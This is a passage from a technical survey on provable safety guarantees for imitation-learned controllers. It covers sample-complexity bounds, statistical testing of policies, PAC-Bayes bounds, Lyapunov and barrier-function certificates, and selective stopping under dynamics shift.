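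With $q=100$, a margin of $r=0.5$ and violations allowed on at most $\eta=1\%$ of runs, this gives 256 million demonstrations. The number falls to 2.56 million for $\eta=10\%$ and rises to 25.6 billion for $\eta=0.1\%$.

That many demonstrations are sufficient, but the argument doesn't show that they are necessary. Markov's inequality allows for the worst case, in which $G$ is exactly $r$ on a few runs and zero on all the others. If $G$ never exceeded twice its average, violations would be impossible once the average fell below 0.25, and about 102,400 demonstrations would be enough. $G$ also adds up the gaps at all steps, but a violation requires a gap of $r$ at a single step. A gap of 0.005 at each of 100 steps makes $G=0.5$ but never brings the car near the line. Finally, the argument treats every deviation as if it pointed toward the forbidden set.

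Measuring error by squared distance can give a better rate. Zhang and colleagues sum the squared distances over the steps, each capped at 1. For $r\le1$, a violation contributes at least $r^2$ to that sum, so $p_F$ is at most the expected sum divided by $r^2$. If the expected sum falls as $1/n$, the required number of demonstrations grows as $1/\eta$ instead of $1/\eta^2$.

The argument compares learner and expert from the same start, which makes little sense when the expert acts at random. If a driver passes an obstacle on the left in some demonstrations and on the right in others, even two of the driver's own runs can end up far apart, and a learner that averages the two courses hits the obstacle. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* therefore compares distributions. It pairs the learner's runs with the expert's so that paired states are as unlikely as possible to differ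 by more than $\varepsilon$ at a given step, and it bounds that probability. For any $\varepsilon$ below $r$, this also bounds the probability of a violation at that step. Because the pairing may differ from step to step, the bounds for each step must be added to bound the probability of a violation anywhere in the run. Keeping that probability to 1% over 100 steps, for example, requires a bound of 0.01% at each step.

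### An expert on the boundary

If the expert drives exactly along the edge of the forbidden set, the margin $r$ is 0 and the bound is infinite. A better proof would not remove this problem. If the learner's steering has a tiny bias that is equally likely to point either way, more demonstrations shrink the bias, but half of all trained policies still cross the edge. A narrow margin also requires many more demonstrations, because reducing $r$ from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the required number by 100.

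Even with no margin, small trajectory error limits the average depth of a violation. Tu and colleagues point out that any Lipschitz function of a trajectory differs between learner and expert by at most its Lipschitz constant times $G$. The deepest intrusion into $F$ has Lipschitz constant 1, so its average is at most $\mathbb{E}[G]$. A small average depth may be acceptable if the boundary of $F$ is a painted line, but not if it is a wall.

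Racing is an example, since a fast line usually uses the full width of the track. In the racing task of *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), ordinary imitation violated the constraints in 15% of episodes. The paper's method follows each imitation step in training with several steps that pull the network's actions toward the nearest safe ones. This reduced violations to 1% at the same lap time, while adding a penalty for violations to the training loss left about six times as many as the paper's method. The task did not meet the conditions of the method's analysis, and the paper attributes the improvement to the data collected during training. An engineer can also ask the demonstrator to keep a margin, which reduces speed somewhat but makes the margin argument usable.

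### Hazards missing from the demonstrations

Rare situations set a limit in the other direction. Suppose a child runs into the road on a share $p$ of all runs, and nothing else in the data shows how to respond. All $n$ demonstrations miss this situation with probability $(1-p)^n$. To see it at least once with 95% probability, one needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac3p .$$

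If each demonstration independently has probability $p$ of containing a hazard, we need 299 demonstrations for $p=1\%$, or 2,995 for $p=0.1\%$, to include that hazard at least once with 95% probability. These numbers are minimums, because one example may not be enough to learn the response. More hazards require more demonstrations. For 100 different hazards with $p=0.1\%$ each, about 7,600 are enough to include every one with 95% probability.

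The figures of 299 and 256 million are both for a violation limit of 1%, so these arguments do little to determine the true requirement. The lower number also applies only if the learner cannot work out the response some other way. For example, a driver who has practiced braking for dogs will probably brake for a child. In Tu and colleagues' doubling example, a rare start was missing from the data, but knowledge of the dynamics and a stability constraint limited the damage. But stability alone doesn't help if the safe response is to leave the usual course.

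### Testing the finished policy

One can also measure a finished policy's violation probability directly by running it from independently drawn starts. If the true probability were 1% or more, 299 runs would all be safe with probability at most $0.99^{299}\approx0.0495$, so 299 safe runs support a violation probability below 1% at 95% confidence. This calculation does not depend on the horizon, the number of parameters or the number of demonstrations.

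*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) applies the same formula to the smallest safety value among $N$ sampled runs. If the car's closest approach to the oncoming lane in 299 runs was 0.2 meters, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of all runs keep at least that distance.

A test can allow for violations if it includes more runs. One violation in 473 runs, or two in 628, still supports a violation rate below 1%. These numbers come from the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution. *CORE-RL* (2026) warns against the usual normal approximation because it is unreliable when failures are rare. After ten safe runs, for instance, the simplest normal interval has zero width and puts the failure rate at exactly zero, while the exact upper limit is 26%.

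Snyder, Hancock and colleagues report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) that real-robot evaluations typically have only 10 to 60 trials per setting. Fifty runs without a violation show, at 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below 5.8%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million such runs, and each run on a real robot could cause the kind of accident the test is meant to rule out.

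The calculation also requires the runs to be independent and to come from the same distribution. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) recommends writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starts before testing. Stopping as soon as the results look good breaks the assumption, as does a change in lighting at sunset. Snyder and colleagues explain that adding trials to an inconclusive fixed-size test invalidates it. Their sequential test for comparing two policies lets the experimenter check the results after every trial, and needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

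The policy must also be final before the test begins. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) uses this condition explicitly in its proof. Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies, each with a true violation rate of 1%, for 299 runs each. There is a 64% chance that at least one policy will have no violations in its test. The engineer would have to test that policy again on new runs before claiming a rate below 1%.

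Deployment conditions must also match the test conditions, because small changes can greatly affect the success rate. Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 runs when the other objects on the table were not red, but in only 4 of 50 with a second red object in view. At 95% confidence, its success rate was at least 64.1% in the first setting and at least 3.5% in the second, and neither bound applies to the other setting.

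For the same reason, 299 runs in one kitchen don't certify a robot for other kitchens. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles a related problem by sampling tasks as well as runs within each task. More runs per task tighten the estimate for that task, and sampling more tasks reduces the uncertainty about new tasks.

Simulation makes millions of runs practical, but it adds another possible mismatch, between the simulator and the hardware. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that a robot moved from simulation to hardware may still place objects accurately while exceeding its force limits. A high success rate on hardware therefore does not show that a safety result from simulation still holds.

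### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") allows the same runs to be used for both training and testing, whereas a held-out test needs runs that are kept out of training. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020) applies the theory to imitation learning in two stages.

1. A generative network learns from the demonstrations to produce many different policies, one for each value of a random vector $z$. Drawing $z$ from a standard normal distribution gives a prior distribution $P_0$ over policies.
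2. The robot practices in $N$ new training environments, such as mugs of different shapes. An optimizer uses the results to shift the distribution of $z$ toward policies that succeed, giving a new distribution $P$.

The cost of a run lies between 0 and 1. Let $\hat C(P)$ be the average cost in the training environments and $C(P)$ the expected cost in new environments from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

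$$C(P)\ \le\ \hat C(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)+\log(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)$, measures how far practice has moved the distribution $P$ from the prior $P_0$. It keeps the optimizer from choosing policies that suit only the training environments. If a run costs 1 when it violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, $C(P)$ is the violation probability.

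The number of demonstrations does not appear in the bound. Demonstrations help only by providing a prior good enough that a small shift from it is enough. The theorem makes no assumption about stability, because the robot measures $\hat C(P)$ by executing its own policies. This measurement requires a simulator or many real practice runs.

The table gives success rates in percent, with guarantees at 99% confidence. The robot column lists three sets of trials.

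| Task | Training environments | After cloning only | Guaranteed | New simulated environments | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 83.3 | 93.0 | 98.4 | 100, 100, 96 |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 84.2 | 88.8 | 93.7 | 80.0, 86.7, 93.3 |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 86.4 | 80.0, 80.0, 80.0 |
| Indoor navigation | 1,000 | 65.4 | 74.1 | 79.9 | not tested |

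The guarantees are fairly tight in simulation. For the easy pushing task, two of the three sets of runs on the robot fell short of the guarantee, which Ren and colleagues attribute to imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics. That may be right, but each set had only 15 runs. Together, the three sets had 39 successes in 45 runs, or 86.7%, and a policy with a true success rate of 88.8% would often do no better in 45 runs.

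These guarantees are far from a violation limit of 1%. Even if the policies never fail in training and $P$ equals the prior, the formula above gives a failure limit of 9.2% for 500 environments at 99% confidence. Ren and colleagues reached 7.0% for the mugs with a tighter version. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula that gives 3.4% in the same ideal case. That formula would need about 1,800 environments without a failure to reach 1%, whereas a separate test at the same confidence needs 459 safe runs.

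Agarwal and colleagues also obtained the prior differently, by training policies on artificial environments, such as hollow cylinders in place of mugs. They then used real-world data to choose among these policies. The bound holds even if the artificial environments are inaccurate, though an unsuitable prior makes it looser. For drone navigation and grasping, they guaranteed success in 80% to 95% of new environments. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) adds network architectures that keep the closed loop stable by design, so stability no longer depends on the sampled data.

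*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) emphasizes that the bound applies to the average over a distribution of policies. An average violation rate of 2% could mean that every policy fails on 2% of runs, or that 2% of the policies always fail. The guarantee therefore covers a robot that draws a new policy for each run, but if the robot draws one policy and keeps it, that policy must be tested separately.

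## Certified controllers, learned barriers and policies that stop

An engineer can sometimes prove that a controller is safe from every starting state in a region without referring to the expert. If a controller provably keeps a car in its lane from every state in some set, that guarantee holds no matter how closely the controller copies a human driver. The demonstrations then mainly determine how well the car drives. Where no such proof is possible, the learner can instead stop before it does harm.

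### A certificate for a neural controller

*Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for training a neural network to imitate an expert while searching for a proof that the network stabilizes the system. The method requires known linear dynamics, $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$, and a safe region with flat sides, such as one defined by upper and lower limits on each state variable.

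The proof uses a Lyapunov function $V(x)=x^\top Px$, a kind of squared distance from the resting state $x=0$. If $V$ falls at every step, a run that starts in the ellipsoid $V(x)\le1$ stays in it and converges to the resting state. If the ellipsoid lies inside the safe region, these runs are also safe. The region of attraction is the set of all safe starting states from which the system converges, and the ellipsoid is a certified part of it.

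The network's nonlinear activation functions make the decrease of $V$ hard to check, so Yin and colleagues bound each one between two straight lines. An example for the toy car is the one-neuron network $\hat\pi(x)=-0.5\tanh(x)$, with the oncoming lane again beginning 0.9 meters from the center. Within that distance, $\tanh(x)$ lies between $0.796\,x$ and $x$, so each step multiplies a deviation by a number between 0.5 and 0.602. Every run that starts in the lane therefore stays there and approaches the center. Without a limit on $x$, the lower line would have slope zero, and the proof would fail because it would have to cover a car that doesn't steer at all.

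For a larger network, let neuron $i$ have input $v_i$ and output $w_i$, and let its two lines have slopes $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. The product $(w_i-\alpha_iv_i)(\beta_iv_i-w_i)$ is then never negative. It is enough to find a matrix $P$ and multipliers $\lambda_i\ge0$ such that

$$V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(w_i-\alpha_iv_i)(\beta_iv_i-w_i)\ <\ 0$$

for all $x$ and $w$ that are not both zero. Since the sum is nonnegative for the real network, $V$ must fall. The left side is quadratic in $x$ and $w$, so the condition says that a certain matrix is negative definite. For fixed weights, this is a linear matrix inequality in $P$ and $\lambda$, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

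During training the weights also change, so the problem is no longer convex. Yin and colleagues change variables to make the inequality convex again, then alternate between adjusting the weights and updating the certificate. The objective favors both a low imitation loss and a large ellipsoid, which conflict. For a simulated car, multiplying the coefficient on ellipsoid size by five enlarged the certified volume by about 10% but made the controller follow the expert less closely.

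The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. A network trained on poor recordings would imitate badly, but its certificate would be just as valid.

The certificate depends on the optimizer's final result. Yin and colleagues stopped training a pendulum controller while its weights still differed from the certified solution by 0.17 in Frobenius norm, so the certificate strictly applies to a slightly different network. An engineer can close this gap by fixing the final weights and solving the matrix inequality again.

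Ellipsoids also leave out much of the safe region when there are many state variables. The largest ellipse in a rectangle covers 79% of it, but the largest ellipsoid in a box covers 31% in four dimensions and 0.25% in ten. The solver's time rises with the cube of the number of variables it solves for, which rises roughly with the square of the number of neurons. Doubling the number of neurons in a large network makes this step about 64 times slower. The networks in these experiments had 20 to 32 neurons.

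A certificate for a linear model may not hold for the real machine. The pendulum's permitted range extends to 2.5 radians, where the linear model overstates the torque from gravity about fourfold. This error makes the pendulum look harder to balance than it is, so the controller may well work, but the certificate doesn't prove that it does. Yin and colleagues leave model errors out of their analysis and note that their convex method could include only limited kinds of error. Outside imitation learning, *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) certifies controllers for pendulums and quadrotors with a verifier that either proves the Lyapunov condition or returns a counterexample.

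### Barrier functions from demonstrations

Safety alone doesn't require convergence to a resting state. A control barrier function $h$ is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For continuous-time dynamics $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, every state in the set must have some action $u$ that satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Well inside the set $h$ may fall quickly, but at the edge, where $h=0$, it may not fall at all. A controller that always chooses such an action therefore never leaves the set. Since the inequality is linear in $u$, a safety filter can take the action of any learned policy and find the smallest change that satisfies it.

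Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn $h$ from an expert's safe trajectories, for known dynamics of this form. Each recorded state $x_i$ comes with an action $u_i$ that kept the system safe, so the learner can require the inequality to hold there with some margin. The learner also needs to know some states where $h$ must be negative, because the constant function $h=1$ satisfies the inequality everywhere but classifies every state as safe.

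A Lipschitz constant extends the condition from recorded states to the states around them. Let

$$q(x,u)=\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha h(x),$$

and suppose that, for a fixed action, $q$ changes by at most $L$ times the change in $x$. If $q(x_i,u_i)\ge\gamma$, the same action keeps $q$ nonnegative at every state within $\gamma/L$ of $x_i$. If balls of this radius around the recorded states cover the safe set, the barrier condition holds throughout it.

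Suppose the toy car's sideways speed equals its steering, $\dot x=u$, and the expert steers by $-0.5x$ as before. With $h(x)=0.81-x^2$, which is zero at the lane edges, and $\alpha=0.5$, we get $\gamma=0.405$ and $L=1.8$, so each recorded state covers 0.225 meters on either side. Four recorded states, at 0.225 and 0.675 meters left and right of the center, certify the entire lane. A million recordings from the exact center would not certify the edges, because together they cover only 0.225 meters on either side.

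With $d$ state variables, a grid that fills a cube of side 1 at a given spacing has $(1/\text{spacing})^d$ points.

| Spacing | Points for $d=2$ | Points for $d=6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 15,625 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 million |
| 0.05 | 400 | 64 million |

The real requirement is higher than the table's figures. At a spacing of 0.1, the middle of a grid cell is 0.07 from the nearest grid point in two dimensions but 0.12 in six. Recorded states also don't form a grid, because successive states lie close together and a stabilizing expert brings all its runs to the same place. Even if every step of a 100-step demonstration landed on a new grid point, covering a million points would take 10,000 demonstrations. For a seven-joint arm with 14 state variables, the same calculation gives $10^{12}$ demonstrations.

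Here the number of demonstrations does affect the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on how large a region the recorded states cover. Since the dynamics are known, an engineer can replace some recordings with calculations by checking on a computer whether a safe action exists at unrecorded states, but this doesn't reduce the number of points needed. Certifying only a narrow tube around the demonstrations takes far fewer points, but the filter then pulls the car back from many safe states.

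*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) addresses model error. It assumes models of the dynamics and sensors, with bounds on the errors of both, and gives conditions on data density and Lipschitz constants under which a barrier is valid. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with camera images as input.

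In the covering argument, the margin $\gamma$ must allow for both model error and the gaps between samples. If the allowance for model error takes up half the margin, each sample covers half the distance, so the learner needs four times as many samples in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six. The guarantee then depends on the error bound, which demonstrations of normal driving may not test.

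### Safe sets from camera images

*To Do or Not to Do* builds a safe set for camera-guided robots and claims to make no assumption about the robot's dynamics. The set consists of the poses from which the robot can see and recognize its goal.

1. The method shifts and rotates the recorded poses to create many candidates nearby.
2. A visibility score is highest when the goal is in the middle of the camera image, and zero when it is out of view.
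3. A 3D reconstruction of the scene supplies the image that the robot would see from each candidate pose. A recognition score measures how closely that image resembles the demonstration images, according to the policy's own vision network.
4. The function $h$ is the product of the two scores. During execution, a recovery controller changes the policy's action as little as possible to keep the robot in the set.

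The recovery controller considerably improved a real arm's success at sorting candy. With 40 demonstrations and a single candy on the table, one policy succeeded in 55–62% of runs without recovery and 85–87% with it, depending on the set of trials. With 45 demonstrations and other candies on the table as distractors, its success rate rose from 50–60% to 82–84%.

The claim is partly right, because nobody has to fit a dynamics model for this. But the proof still makes an assumption about the dynamics: that the robot is fully actuated, meaning it can move in any direction at any moment. A slow arm with a good tracking controller comes close to meeting this assumption, but a car does not. Suppose a car is 0.1 meters from the oncoming lane, drifting toward it at 1 meter per second, and its tires can slow the drift by at most 2 meters per second each second. It needs 0.25 meters to stop drifting,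 so it will cross the line. A safe set defined only by position would still include this state, whereas a barrier function for the true dynamics would rule it out because it would also account for speed.

Two of the paper's formulas also conflict with its proof. Neither score can be negative, so the stated rule $h\ge0$ admits every pose, and the set needs a positive threshold instead. The recovery controller's inequality is also reversed. At the edge of the set, where $h=0$, it would prevent the robot from moving back inside. The recovery controller's success suggests that this mistake is in the text, not the code.

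Staying in the set doesn't guarantee success either, since a policy could hover in front of a visible goal forever. The experiments measure task completion, not collisions or other harm, so they are good evidence that steering a robot back to familiar views improves performance but weak evidence for a safety guarantee. More demonstrations can add familiar views, but no bound relates the number of demonstrations to the chance of failure.

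### A second layer that corrects disturbances

A controller can also correct errors in its model while it runs. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) combines two layers that an engineer can design separately. The upper layer is a policy trained with TaSIL, the derivative-matching method of Pfrommer and colleagues. The lower layer is the adaptive controller $\mathcal L_1$-DRAC, which needs no training.

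The lower layer predicts the next state from the known model and treats the difference between the predicted and measured states as an estimate of the disturbance. It smooths this estimate with a low-pass filter and adds a correction to the policy's action. If a crosswind pushes the toy car 0.1 meters to the side at every step, a policy that steers by $-0.5x$ settles 0.2 meters off center, however well it imitates the expert. The lower layer measures the 0.1-meter error in each prediction and steers against the wind by that amount, which brings the car back to the center. It cannot cancel gusts that change faster than its filter allows.

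The two layers together address four kinds of shift: the learned policy's own errors, a different distribution of starting states, forces missing from the model, and random noise. Let $X_t$ be the state of the real system with both layers and $x^\star_t$ the expert's state under the known model. By the triangle inequality,

$$\max_t\ \mathbb E\|X_t-x^\star_t\|\ \le\ \rho_{\text{policy}}(n)+\rho_{\text{model}} .$$

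The first term falls as $\log(n)/n$, and the second doesn't depend on $n$. If the first term equals $\log(n)/n$ and the second is 0.05, the bound is 0.20 with 20 demonstrations, 0.096 with 100 and 0.057 with 1,000, and it never drops below 0.05 however many are added.

Gahlawat and colleagues assume that the missing forces and the noise have known bounds, and that the model is known to contract under the expert's control. They also have to know exactly how the inputs act on the system. The lower layer can cancel only disturbances that its inputs can counteract directly.

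Gahlawat and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the combined bound. The lower layer requires the model to contract under the *learned* policy, but they assume contraction only under the expert policy. They expect to make the lower layer robust to the difference between the two. The theorem also requires the learned policy to keep the model's state bounded, which TaSIL doesn't directly ensure. For now, they therefore state the combined result relative to the starting states in the dataset, rather than new expert starting states drawn from the same distribution.

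The experiment simulated a system with four state variables and a separate input for each, using 20 training trajectories. The TaSIL policy worked well on the known model but became unstable under disturbances. Adding the lower layer kept the deviation from the expert bounded. This supports dividing the work between the layers, although a system with an input for every state variable is the easiest case for this approach.

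### Stopping when the policies disagree

All these methods need some knowledge of how the dynamics can change. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) allow the dynamics to change arbitrarily but let the learner stop in the middle of a run, which they call selective imitation. The learner receives $m$ ordinary demonstrations from a training environment and $n$ recordings from the new environment, which show the same expert's states but not its actions. In driving, these recordings could be dashcam footage from another city.

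The learner should rarely stop in the training environment. In the new environment, its cost before stopping should be at most slightly higher than the expert's would be under the same stopping rule. The first requirement rules out a learner that always stops, and a learner that never stops may not meet the second.

For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues' algorithm keeps every policy that agrees with all the recorded actions. It picks one of them to drive and a few others as validators, and stops as soon as a validator would act differently from the driver. The risk is that the expert would have deviated from the driver before any validator did. If the expert and $K$ validators were independent draws from the same distribution over the remaining policies, then by symmetry the expert would be the first to disagree with probability at most $1/(K+1)$, or 5% for 19 validators. A minimax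 argument shows that some random choice of validators achieves the same bound whichever remaining policy is the expert's. The number of validators needed for a given bound doesn't depend on the horizon or the size of the policy class.

Let $B$ again be the largest possible total cost of a run. To keep both the training stop rate and the extra cost divided by $B$ below $\epsilon$, the learner needs on the order of

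$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2}$$

recordings of each kind, up to logarithmic factors. The horizon enters only through $B$ and $|\Pi|$, as in Foster and colleagues' bound. Treating each step as a separate decision would multiply the number by $H^2$.

Allowing any change in the dynamics makes the required number of demonstrations grow as $1/\epsilon^2$, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for ordinary imitation without a change. In the earlier example with 50 states and three actions, the elimination bound gives about 600 demonstrations for $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$. Goel and colleagues' theorem, with its explicit constants, gives about 500,000 demonstrations and 2.4 million recordings without actions. The constants are surely loose, but a known lower bound shows that the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate for demonstrations is tight.

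Two fitted policies rarely choose exactly the same steering angle, so this rule would trigger a stop almost immediately. A version for stochastic policies sums the Hellinger distances between the policies' action distributions and stops when the total passes a threshold. Its guarantee requires between $1/\epsilon^3$ and $1/\epsilon^5$ demonstrations, depending on how much the expert's cost varies, and $1/\epsilon^3$ is unavoidable even for a single step.

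The guarantee allows many tasks to go unfinished. With $\epsilon=0.1$, up to 100 of 1,000 runs may end early in the training environment, and all 1,000 may end early in the new one. A policy that stops at the first step in every new situation fully satisfies the second requirement, because the model includes no penalty for stopping. Goel and colleagues can limit stops in the new environment only if it is similar enough to the training environment.

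They tested the idea on a simulated moon lander, with 30 demonstrations in still air and 30 recordings without actions in wind. With a suitable threshold, the learner almost never handed over control in still air but often did in wind. This shows that disagreement between policies can reveal a change in the dynamics. The experiment doesn't test the bound, because it used the stochastic version and replaced the theorem's choice of validators with a simpler search.

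Stopping can itself be dangerous. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry roads that pulls over in a blizzard. But pulling over means steering and braking on ice, which the car has not learned to do, and halting in a fast lane may be worse than driving on. They also analyze a version in which the expert takes over at the stop and the learner is penalized for the rest of the run too. A small extra penalty then means that the learner rarely hands over in a state from which the expert can't recover. This requires an expert who is ready immediately. At 30 meters per second, the car travels 60 meters before a driver who needs two seconds can take over. A certified controller could bring the car to a halt instead, but certifying it would require a model of the icy road.
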